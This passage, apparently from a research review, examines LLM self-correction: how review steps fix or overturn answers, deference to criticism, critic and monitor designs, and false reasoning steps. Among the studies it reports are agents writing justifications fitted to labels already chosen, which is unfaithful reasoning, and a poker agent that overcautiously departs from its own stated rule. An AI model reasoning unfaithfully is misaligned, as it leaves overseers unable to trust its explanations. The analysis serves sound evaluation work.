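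The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also sorted their own errors into types, but DeepSeek's percentages can't come from a total of 30, so they seem to cover only some of its errors. The earlier figures from Yang and colleagues are mixed. GPT-4 Turbo fixed a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did on GSM8K (24% against 34%) and BoolQ (41% against 59%), but a much larger share on MMLU (50% against 21%).

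Li tested only wrong answers, so the study doesn't show whether revision would have helped any of the three models overall. A model that changed every answer could do well on such a test. The models also differed greatly in how many right answers they could lose before revision did net harm. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, and losing just five of them would have cancelled its five corrections. GPT-3.5 could have lost 45 of its 332, or nearly 14%.

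### What net accuracy hides

Most studies report accuracy before and after revision, which shows the net change but not how many answers the model fixed or broke. Reitich shows that little else can be recovered from these totals. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 mathematics problems right before the first round of revision and 183 after it. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model fixed between 0 and 9 answers and broke between 8 and 17 correct ones. CS could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

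A net change near zero can mean that the review changed almost nothing or that its corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. When the customs agent reviewed its own work, the net loss was about one product in 632. It may have changed almost no codes, or it may have corrected 59 wrong ones and replaced 60 right ones with wrong ones. Zhang found both patterns in the records of two models on GSM8K. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 by correcting 27 and making 31 wrong. OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers before and after, and no answer changed between right and wrong. Its reviewer had to reply "keep" or "change", and the software kept the original answer if the reply was unclear.

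The table shows the two rates beside the net result, using figures from Zhang and from Stav and colleagues. Stav and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all cases, so the last two columns show their figures divided by the share of answers that were right or wrong at the start. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks and HLE is a set of expert-level questions, both multiple-choice here.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
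|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 6% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 19% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 5% | 35% |

On a second attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on BBEH fell by only half a point, but the model abandoned more than a third of its initially correct answers. On HLE, its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it abandoned three-quarters of its initially correct answers. It probably never had good grounds for those answers, and many were likely lucky guesses that the second attempt replaced with other guesses. Without the figure for abandoned answers, the HLE gain could be mistaken for the result of careful checking.

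The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed correct answers to wrong ones about three and a half times as often, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell 1.1. The difference comes entirely from their starting accuracy. If a company keeps a revision step because it greatly helped an early agent with low accuracy, the step could start to lower accuracy as the agent improves, even if the way the agent revises doesn't change.

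The rates also depend on the denominator. Mistral Large went from right to wrong on 2.1% of SAT cases, which was 6% of its right answers. Claude Haiku did so on 13.25% of BBEH cases, which was 38% of its right answers. A report should therefore give the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these rates and see how many cases each is based on. For an accurate agent, CL will be based on many cases and CS on few, as with DeepSeek's 30 errors.

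Separate rates also let a company weight mistakes differently. In the worked example, the agent at 60% fixes 120 labels and breaks 30, so revision is worthwhile unless a broken label costs more than four times what a fixed one saves, ignoring the price of the extra call. Broken labels might well cost that much if most are "refer" changed to "approve", because the company then pays claims that a manager should have seen.

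Both rates depend on the model, the mix of cases and the wording of the review request. In Reitich's arithmetic experiments, one model solved problems again after reading another model's solution. One pair of rates for all the problems predicted accuracy to within about a point as long as the mix of simple and complicated problems stayed the same. When Reitich applied that pair to problems of a single difficulty level, the average error rose to seven points. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved that error. For expense claims, this would mean measuring the rates separately for claims that one rule settles and claims that depend on an exception.

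## Why criticism overturns right answers, and which reviews help

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models give up right answers after a review. Models may give criticism too much weight, answer the question again instead of correcting the first answer, or treat their own words differently from other people's. Some models may also change their answers more readily than others. More than one of these explanations can be true, and each has different consequences for how to design a review.

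### Stubborn until contradicted

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models two attempts at questions such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given town. Before the second attempt, they showed the model an answer from a fictitious second model, with one of six stated accuracies from 50% to 100%. This answer agreed with the model's first answer, contradicted it or was left blank. They also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". Combining these variations gave 36 conditions, and the study's main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each.

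Replacing the answer with "xx" works because a language model, unlike a person, has no memory of a conversation beyond the text it is given.

Gemma never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank. After contrary advice, it changed 39% of its visible answers and 85% of its hidden ones. When the experimenters told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, showing the answer no longer affected how often Gemma changed it, so the effect was specific to its own answers. Gemma also did more than copy the visible answer. On a task so easy that it made no mistakes, it changed 74.5% of the answers that the experimenters had swapped for wrong ones, but only 8.8% of its own.

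To judge whether Gemma gave the advice too much weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence. They measured confidence from the probabilities that Gemma gave the two options, after calibrating these against its actual accuracy. If c is the confidence in the first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, the confidence after contrary advice should be

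c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

Suppose the expense agent is choosing between "refer" and "approve" and is 80% confident in "refer". An adviser that is right 70% of the time says "approve". By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence in "refer" should fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%, so it should still choose "refer". When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence after contrary advice by an average of 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. After supporting advice, it raised its confidence by about the right amount.

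Under the rule, a model choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. Gemma switched far more readily than this when its answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

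Gemma usually followed advice labelled in the prompt as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, unless its own confidence was above 77%. It also gave contrary advice about twice the proper weight when its earlier answer was visible, although its tendency to keep a visible answer partly hid this effect.

GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but it does not provide the probabilities needed for the Bayesian comparison. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may teach models to defer to criticism, but they did not test this by comparing models with and without such training.

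Asking a model to review its answer can affect it like contrary advice, even if the request expresses no opinion. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* compares the effects of "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" on the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. After either prompt, the model's preference between the right and the wrong answer developed in nearly the same way from layer to layer. When told "Are you sure? Think and answer again." after answering yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 58.8% of its right answers, GPT-4o 11.3% and DeepSeek-R1 7.9%. Accuracy fell for all nine models tested.

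On this account, a review that doesn't hint at a mistake should do little harm. Gemma's behaviour with blank advice fits that prediction.

### A correction or a new answer

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue that a model asked to reconsider mostly produces a new answer and does little to correct the old one. They gave five models and a group of non-expert annotators the same tasks and instructions. Each answered once, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. The tasks were guessing a film review's rating from 1 to 10, choosing which of four rationales explains a given answer to a mathematics question, and answering questions about the order of events. The table shows scores before and after reconsideration for the average annotator and three of the models.

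| | Film ratings (mean squared error, lower is better) | Rationales | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |

People improved on all three tasks. On the rationales task, people and Claude started with equal scores, but people gained five points while Claude lost more than one. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 also lost about a point on this task.

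Tao and colleagues also tested whether seeing the first answer made a difference by having the models answer a second time without it, and they repeated the comparison ten times. On the rationales, four of the five models did about equally well either way, and Claude did two points worse when it saw its answer. On the order of events, Claude did 1.8 points better when it saw its answer, a statistically significant difference, although they report that no model gained significantly. On film ratings, all five models did worse when they saw their first answer, so answering afresh cannot fully explain the results there. The models' ratings may have drifted towards the ones they give by default.

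Equal accuracy suggests, but does not prove, that reconsidering is the same process as answering afresh. Another result from Tao and colleagues also fits this explanation. On the rationales, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Fresh answers would produce the same pattern, though Tao and colleagues take it as a sign that the models detect their errors. Suppose the expense agent labels a certain claim correctly in nine runs out of ten. If it starts again, it will change 10% of its right labels and at least 90% of its wrong ones, even if it detects no errors.

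Models also tended to revise other models' answers towards their own. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate on the rationales, improved most of the answers it revised, while weaker models did not. If a reviewer works by substituting its own answer, the result depends largely on the reviewer's accuracy, and a company with a stronger model could have it classify the case directly.

The theoretical part of the argument goes too far. Tao and colleagues measure the effect of a revision in bits, as

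ΔI = log₂(p₂ / p₁),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the right answer before and after it. If the probability of "refer" falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the revision has lost one bit. They acknowledge that this is accuracy in another unit. They then claim that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer without outside information. But the policy and the case file already determine the right label for an expense claim. An agent that gets it wrong may need better reasoning more than it needs information, and a second attempt can supply that. Mistral Large's accuracy on logic puzzles nearly doubled on a second look, with no outside help.

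The wording of the second request may also have made models more likely to change their answers. It described the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when it was the model's own, and asked the model to agree or disagree. In the latitude experiment, Gemma's tendency to stick with an answer disappeared once the prompt attributed that answer to another model. Models may therefore revise less in ordinary use, where the context shows which answers are their own.

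### The same claim from another speaker

Chat software labels each piece of text a model reads with a role, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. Chen, Su and colleagues tested whether these labels affect how models handle errors in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026). They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's reasoning and kept the tasks where the agent carried on without correcting it. They then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they first repeated the false statement verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. A language model judged whether the agent explicitly rejected the statement.

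| Model (mathematics) | Statement only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 93% |

At least one outside role significantly raised the rate in 10 of 12 model-task combinations. Repetition alone explains little of this increase. When Chen and colleagues repeated the statement inside Qwen's own reasoning, the rate rose by only seven points, which was not significant. General warnings did no better, and after "Previous thoughts may contain errors", Qwen rejected the false statement 3% of the time, less often than after the plain request for an audit.

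More flagging did not lead to significantly better final answers. The agents often reached the right answer without mentioning the planted error, so flagging had less room to improve answers than the table suggests. Each setting had at most 30 tasks, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents fail to correct themselves largely because of role labels and much less because they lack the ability. Their results support this for flagging errors, but every statement they planted was false, so an agent that rejected anything a user repeated to it would have scored perfectly. The experiment would also need true statements in the same roles to show that outside roles improve judgement. This matters in practice because Gemma overreacts to contrary advice, and relabelling an agent's answer as someone else's could make the agent more likely to reject right answers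 too.

### How readily a model changes its answer

In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) divide a review into two decisions, whether to reopen the existing answer and what to answer instead. They count every changed answer as a "detection", though a model can change its answer by chance.

Models differed greatly in how readily they reopened an answer. When asked to review their own answers to hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 changed 10.2% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 1.2%, although the two models were about equally accurate. On graduate-level science questions, the rates were 21.7% and 5.2%. Nilayam and colleagues infer that each model has a fairly stable threshold for reopening an answer.

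The study uses this threshold to explain several puzzling results. In debates, where copies of a model read and revise one another's answers, accuracy stops rising after a few rounds because no errors remain that the copies would reopen. Debate no longer improves strong models on school mathematics because they have few errors left to correct. Self-review lowers accuracy when a model reopens many answers and often replaces them with wrong ones. The threshold describes these differences well, but the study does not establish what determines it.

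When models changed their answers, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong across 14 combinations of model, test and method. Accuracy can still rise, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower it. In debates on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's new answers were wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The error rates therefore don't support Nilayam and colleagues' conclusion that adding rounds or agents cannot improve accuracy.

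They also report that fewer than 2% of changes affected answers that had been right, but their own figures contradict this. GPT-4.1 changed 126 of its roughly 580 science answers when it reviewed them, and 43 of the new answers were right. If almost all the changes had started from wrong answers, accuracy would have risen by about seven points. Instead it fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, so the model must have lost about 55 right answers. Some of these losses could be answers that the scoring software failed to read. Even so, the main problem in this test seems to be that the model overturned right answers, which the paper's title doesn't mention.

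### A critic that checks one kind of label

A critic is a second model call that reviews an answer and may request a change. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (Dunivin, Noori and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to rule-based classification. In it, GPT-4o applied a codebook to 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discuss whether open-source projects have met its standards. For each of six codes, the model decided whether the email qualified and gave a brief reason. For example, the code for mentor engagement applies when an email describes the quality of a project's mentoring, but not when it just mentions a mentor.

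One of the researchers checked 60 positive labels for each code and found that between 8% and 53% were false, depending on the code. In every error, either the model had not followed the code's definition or the email debated a criterion without using it to judge the project.

For the four codes with the most false labels, a second GPT-4o call then reviewed every positive label. It received the definition, the email and the first model's reason, and had to look for those two errors. It explained its analysis before giving a verdict and could reject a label only if none of the reasons for it held up. Dunivin and colleagues do not state how many valid labels this review removed, but their published rates imply the following counts.

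| Code | False labels removed | Valid labels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 |
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 |
| Technical and market | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 |
| Total | 67 of 88 | 12 of 152 |

The share of valid labels among the positives rose from 63% to 87%, but the critic rejected a quarter of the valid labels for mentor engagement. Dunivin and colleagues also estimated F1, which combines the share of positive labels that are right with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1. Their estimate for the whole set of emails rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement, from 0.52 to 0.69 for the technical code, and by 0.04 to 0.05 for the other two codes.

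These figures probably make the critic look better than it is, because the researchers used the same audited emails to write its instructions and to test it. The person who judged the labels had also read the first model's reasons.

#### Why the narrow target matters

The critic reviewed only positive labels, about 15% of the total, which avoided most of the work of a full review and also protected right answers. Of the labels it reviewed, 37% were wrong. It removed 76% of the wrong labels and 8% of the right ones. By the break-even formula, a critic with these rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 91% of the labels it reviews are right.

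Most emails don't mention mentoring, and the first model correctly left most of those unlabelled, so about 96% of its decisions on this code were right. A critic with the same error rates would have lowered accuracy if it had reviewed every decision.

A critic that reviews only positive labels cannot find cases that the first model missed. Dunivin and colleagues therefore recommend setting the first model to assign positive labels liberally when true cases are rare. They suggest also checking a sample of the negative labels when true cases are common.

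The critic's instructions also needed several revisions. An early version made the critic follow a rigid decision tree, which seemed to keep it from checking whether any valid reason for the label remained. The critic also tended to reject a label as soon as it found one bad reason. The final prompt states twice that one error does not cancel a good reason, but the critic still sometimes failed to follow this instruction.

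A company could target its expense reviews in the same way. If an audit showed that the agent often fails to apply the 20-euro exception, the critic would review only claims rejected for a missing receipt and check the amount on each. It would catch the wrongly rejected taxi claim without reopening any claim labeled "refer" or "approve".

### Separating the monitor from the corrector

The Apache critic could only confirm or reject a label. *Knowing When to Critique* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaCrit, which also separates judging an answer from rewriting it. One model call answers the question. A second, the monitor, assesses the answer but may not rewrite it. A third criticises the reasoning using that assessment, and a fourth combines everything into a final answer. All four run on every question, but the final answer should change little if the monitor finds little wrong.

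The main tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and CIAR has 50 reasoning problems with counterfactual premises.

| Method | TruthfulQA | CIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 70.4% | 24% |
| MetaCrit without the monitor | 75.3% | 48% |
| MetaCrit without the corrector | 76.6% | 42% |
| MetaCrit | 94.1% | 84% |

The monitor and the corrector both contributed a great deal on these tests, but much less on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, where the full system scored 75.3%, compared with 73.7% without the monitor and 75.0% without the corrector. With a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, MetaCrit raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 94.3% to 98.8%. The scores are totals, so they don't show how many right answers the system overturned. MetaCrit costs about five times as much per question as the step-by-step prompt.

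Hou and colleagues also added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to the prompts of eight other methods. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell for all eight, and for Self-Refine it fell from 75.9% to 18.2%, which shows that one general instruction to be suspicious can greatly reduce accuracy. They conclude that accuracy fell because the added sentence made the model criticise while it was still answering. But the sentence was also far vaguer than MetaCrit's instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the criticism's placement from the effect of its wording.

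A monitor alone is not enough. Four other methods with monitoring and correction steps scored between 52% and 68% on TruthfulQA, below the step-by-step prompt. Hou and colleagues attribute this to monitors in earlier systems also being able to change the answer. This is plausible, but the systems differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the same system with and without letting the monitor change the answer.

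### Review teams and routine checks

A reviewer is often part of a larger team of agents, which makes its contribution hard to measure. *Beyond Manual Media Coding* (Doropoulos, Karapalidou and colleagues, 2025) compared a team with single prompts on 200 news articles about US tariffs, using a codebook of 26 questions and 122 possible codes. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick achieved an F1 of 0.757 with a single prompt and 0.805 as a team of four, with three experts (in media, politics and trade) and a reviewer.

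The team also had a shared memory and a planning step, so the reviewer may have contributed little of the gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.822 with a single prompt, so choosing a better model raised accuracy more than organising a weaker one into a team, although Doropoulos and colleagues found the team cheaper for the accuracy it gave.

Reasoning models also check their own work without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these checks in four models' solutions to mathematics problems, using GPT-5 to classify each step. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, rechecks of earlier results made up roughly 40 to 58% of the steps in which the model reflected on its work. About 85 to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

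A recheck that finds no error may still be worthwhile, because nobody knows in advance which rechecks will find one. Long and colleagues therefore tested the effect of skipping some rechecks. They collected past rechecks and noted whether each had found an error. When a model began a recheck similar to ones that had found nothing, their system prompted it to move on. This shortened the solutions by up to 20.3% without loss of accuracy.

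Routine checks of this kind waste time but rarely overturn an answer, whereas a user's challenge often does. In the latitude experiment, Gemma likewise kept every visible answer until an adviser contradicted it. A developer who wants fewer right answers overturned should therefore look first at the reviews that the software or the user imposes.

### What a useful review needs

A review is more likely to help if it brings new information. Tao and colleagues tested the simplest kind by telling models whether their answers to the rationale task were right, without revealing the correct option. All five models did better than when they reconsidered unaided, by 1.1 to 7.4 points, and each kept at least 97% of its right answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed only 17%, below the 33% expected from picking at random among the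 three remaining options. For the weaker models, the information mainly prevented changes to right answers.

That signal came from the answer key. A real reviewer could instead supply a rule that the agent never opened, a corrected fact or the result of a calculation. Tao and colleagues recommend such outside checks but did not test them. Gemma gave even worthless advice a lot of weight, which suggests that it may also be safer for a reviewer to pass on evidence than a bare verdict. For example, a reviewer could tell the expense agent "The fare was 18 euros", which it can check against rule 1, instead of "I think this is wrong", which only gives it a reason to change its label.

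The review should also test a specific rule. The Apache critic did this and worked well overall, but Dunivin and colleagues did not compare it with a general critic on the same labels. Its success could be due partly to the choice of labels, or to the requirement that no valid reason remain. General warnings did poorly in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues, which suggests that a specific test is better, but those experiments used other tasks.

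The third condition is that the reviewer must name an error before changing the label. Tao and colleagues tested this on film ratings by replacing the request to agree or disagree with an instruction to revise only after identifying a specific error. The models revised much less often and lost less accuracy, though they still lost some. None of these studies tested the requirement by itself on a task with ordered rules and exceptions. The requirement may work better there, because a reviewer can point to a clause in a policy more easily than to a mistake in a film rating.

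A reviewer can also report an error that does not exist, for instance by citing an invented exemption for small claims. The software could require the reviewer to quote the clause it relies on, and could then search the policy for that quotation. This check would catch an invented rule but not a misreading of a real one.

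## Reasoning steps that sound right and are false

Searching the policy for a quoted clause catches only some kinds of false explanation. An agent can misquote or invent a rule, invent or alter a fact, or draw a conclusion that does not follow from its own premises. It can also choose a label and then write a justification for it. The table illustrates each problem with the contractor's 18-euro taxi ride without a receipt, which the agent should label "refer".

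| Problem | What the agent writes | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated rule | "Rule 3 covers only contractors' claims over 100 euros, so I approve this one." | Rule 3 has no minimum amount. |
| Misstated fact | "The claimant is an employee, so rule 3 does not apply and I approve the claim." | The claimant is a contractor. |
| Invalid inference | "Rule 3 refers contractors' claims, and this is a contractor's claim, so I approve it." | The premises lead to "refer". |
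| Fitted justification | "Rule 3 exists to catch large invoices, so I approve the claim." | The agent had already chosen "approve" because the fare was small. |

A fitted justification is a form of unfaithful reasoning, so a reader cannot detect it from the policy and the case file alone. If the label is right, the justification can be entirely true. But it often contains one of the other errors, because when the rules and facts determine the label, a full defense of a wrong label must contain a false statement or an invalid inference.

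*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes one test for fitted justifications, which is to insert a mistake into the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. For example, a tester could change "contractor" to "employee" in the expense agent's reasoning. If the agent still answers "refer", the label may not depend on that sentence, or the agent may have reread the file and ignored the mistake.

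In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and company reports. They separate unsupported premises from invalid inferences because the two need different repairs. An agent that misquotes rule 3 has to reread the policy, while one that draws the wrong conclusion from correct premises only has to redo the last step. They also record when later steps reuse an earlier error. If the expense agent invents the 100-euro minimum and applies it to three claims, correcting the rule would fix all three. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a similar category, "premise hijacking", for a model that accepts a false assumption and reasons correctly from it.

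### Breaking a rule just after restating it

Wang's poker study, from June 2026, shows invalid inferences clearly because the agent writes down everything a reader needs to check them. Before each decision it gives its equity (its expected share of the pot), its break-even share, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. The break-even share is

cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling).

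An agent that must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50 needs an equity of at least 10/60, or about 0.167, to break even on average. Under the rule, the agent folds if its equity is below this break-even share, raises if its equity is more than 0.05 above the share, and calls otherwise.

In the earlier case where the agent called with an equity of 0.42, the threshold for raising was only 0.217. The agent considered a raise "not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents". The equity estimate should already have reflected those opponents, so the agent in effect counted them twice.

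Wang had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 play 150 hands in this format. For each decision, a program estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals and applied a similar threshold rule to get a reference action. Haiku chose the reference action in 62.1% of 1,928 decisions. Wang could sort 653 of the other 731 decisions by cause, and also sorted DeepSeek-Reasoner's departures from the reference action this way. DeepSeek-Reasoner is a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

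| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity wrong by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied to plausible inputs | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied its own rule in 11.3% of all decisions and DeepSeek in 3.1%. DeepSeek mostly went wrong by misjudging its equity, which it tended to underestimate. Only 62% of DeepSeek's responses contained the labelled lines, but Wang argues that the missing lines are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

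In 217 of Haiku's 218 misapplications, the agent called, checked or folded when its rule required a raise. Its stated equity was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, so these were not close decisions. Wang infers that Haiku could compare the numbers but let phrases such as "a weak hand" override the result, because poor arithmetic would cause errors in both directions. But an agent that should raise can only err by being too cautious, so if the rule required a raise in most hands, even random errors would be mostly cautious. A fair test would also need the error rate in hands where the agent should have folded.

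A second experiment supports Wang's explanation more directly. When the prompt told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. But the prompt also told Haiku that it must raise above the threshold "even with a weak-looking hand", so some of the gain may come from a push towards raising rather than from stricter use of rules in general. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% still erred towards caution.

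Wang's breakdown depends partly on the reference actions, although Wang presents it as a check of the agent against its own words, which would hold even if those actions were poor. Wang looked for misapplied rules only among decisions that differed from the reference, so the count leaves out cases where the agent broke its rule but happened to choose the reference action. The true rate of invalid inference could be higher.

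Giving the model the rule did not reliably help. In separate runs, Haiku chose the reference action in 54.6% of decisions with the rule in its prompt and in 61.0% when the prompt only asked it to think step by step. The customs agents also gained little or nothing from decision rules in their instructions.

Agents nearly always carried out the decisions they stated. Haiku's action contradicted its labelled decision only 0.7% of the time. When Wang used a program to extract the decision from free text, the apparent rate was 26.4%, largely because the program counted options the agent had only considered as decisions. Researchers who want to compare an agent's reasoning with its label should have the agent state its conclusion on a separate line.

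### False steps in legal work

LexAgentHallu, a test of legal agents that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, covers a much wider range of errors. It has 3,414 questions on Chinese law and sorts errors into 27 types in two layers. The substantive layer has 19 types of error about the law and its application. An agent might cite Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles, leave out an exception that decides the case, or write that a couple divorced by agreement with no support in the case. The procedural layer has eight types of error in how the agent works, such as misreading a tool's output, forgetting an earlier fact, or drawing an invalid inference. For example, an agent might conclude that a statute's requirement of intent is met when the facts show only negligence.

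Zhou and colleagues classify justifications fitted to a conclusion already reached as premature closure. In their example, an agent decides on a criminal charge before it has read all the facts, then cites only statutes that support that charge. Their definition requires both that the agent fail to consider alternatives and that the trace contain no balanced comparison of the possible answers. The definition would therefore not cover an agent that settled on an answer early but then wrote a comparison that looked balanced.

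Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and framework (the software that organises an agent's steps). ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and LawThinker adds a second pass that checks the agent's findings. LRAS is a family of models trained for legal search. The table gives the share of runs with at least one error for some of the combinations.

| Model and framework | Any error | Substantive error | Procedural error |
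|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ReAct | 89.0% | 87.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4, ReAct | 90.9% | 90.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-5.4, LawThinker | 90.9% | 90.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, ReAct | 95.7% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LawThinker | 98.7% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| LRAS 14B | 91.1% | 90.9% | 58.0% |

Gemini with ReAct had the lowest overall rate. LawThinker lowered GPT-5.4's rate of procedural errors but raised Qwen's, so a framework's effect can depend on the model. These rates cover each layer as a whole, so they don't show which agents were most prone to premature closure.

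The reasoning behind correct answers was not much more reliable. On average, 68% of correct answers contained a substantive error, and the share stayed between 61% and 78% across all combinations of model and framework. The share with a procedural error varied far more, from 7% to 85%. GPT-5.4 with ReAct made procedural errors in only 8% of its correct answers. Choosing a better model or framework can apparently reduce procedural errors while leaving many misstatements of the law in an agent's reasoning.

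#### How far to trust the rates

To label the errors, Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each question's verified answer to draft a checklist, with every item tied to one type of legal error. Legal experts then corrected the items. A judge model read each full trace under seven prompts, one for each group of errors, and marked the passage where it found a violation. Three experts independently checked samples from both stages.

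| Stage | Agreement between model and experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist items | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Judge's verdicts | 86.9% | 95.1% |

The judge agreed with the experts less often than they agreed with one another, and these agreement rates are not corrected for chance. Counting runs with "at least one error" also magnifies the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly reported each of the 19 substantive errors in 3% of the runs that did not contain it, and these mistakes were independent, 44% of flawless runs would appear to have at least one error. The 68% figure may therefore be too high, but the agreement rates don't show by how much because they don't separate false alarms from missed errors.

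Zhou and colleagues also found that certain errors tend to occur together. Confusing the rank of legal sources coincided with mixing up doctrinal positions seven times as often as it would if the two errors were independent. For errors about deadlines and errors about appeals, the figure was 2.8 times. The researchers conclude that such errors share a cause, but the questions could explain part of the pattern, since only some of them give an agent the chance to get both a deadline and an appeal wrong.

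### Right answers from small models

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a similar problem outside law, in 10,734 traces from three models with seven to eight billion parameters. The models answered school mathematics problems (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA). In Advani's example, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2, and writes that the result is 12. That is the correct answer, but 0.2 × 80 is 16, so the model made two mistakes that cancelled out.

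Three language models scored every step as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong. Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. The table shows the share of correct answers with flawed traces.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

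Advani describes the reasoning in 50 to 69% of correct answers as fundamentally flawed, but that label covers any trace whose step scores average below 0.8, which can include minor flaws. A two-step trace with one partly flawed step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step trace with one completely wrong step scores exactly 0.8 and does not. On a task with ordered rules, that wrong step could be the one that handles the exception deciding the case. The judges agreed reasonably well on individual steps, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66.

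Asking the models to check themselves made their reasoning slightly worse. Advani measured the change in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. Asking the models to critique and correct their reasoning lowered the score by 0.14 on average, and telling them to verify each step lowered it by 0.15. The two prompts made the reasoning worse in 78% of the combinations tested. Self-checking can therefore worsen the explanation as well as the answer, at least in models this small.

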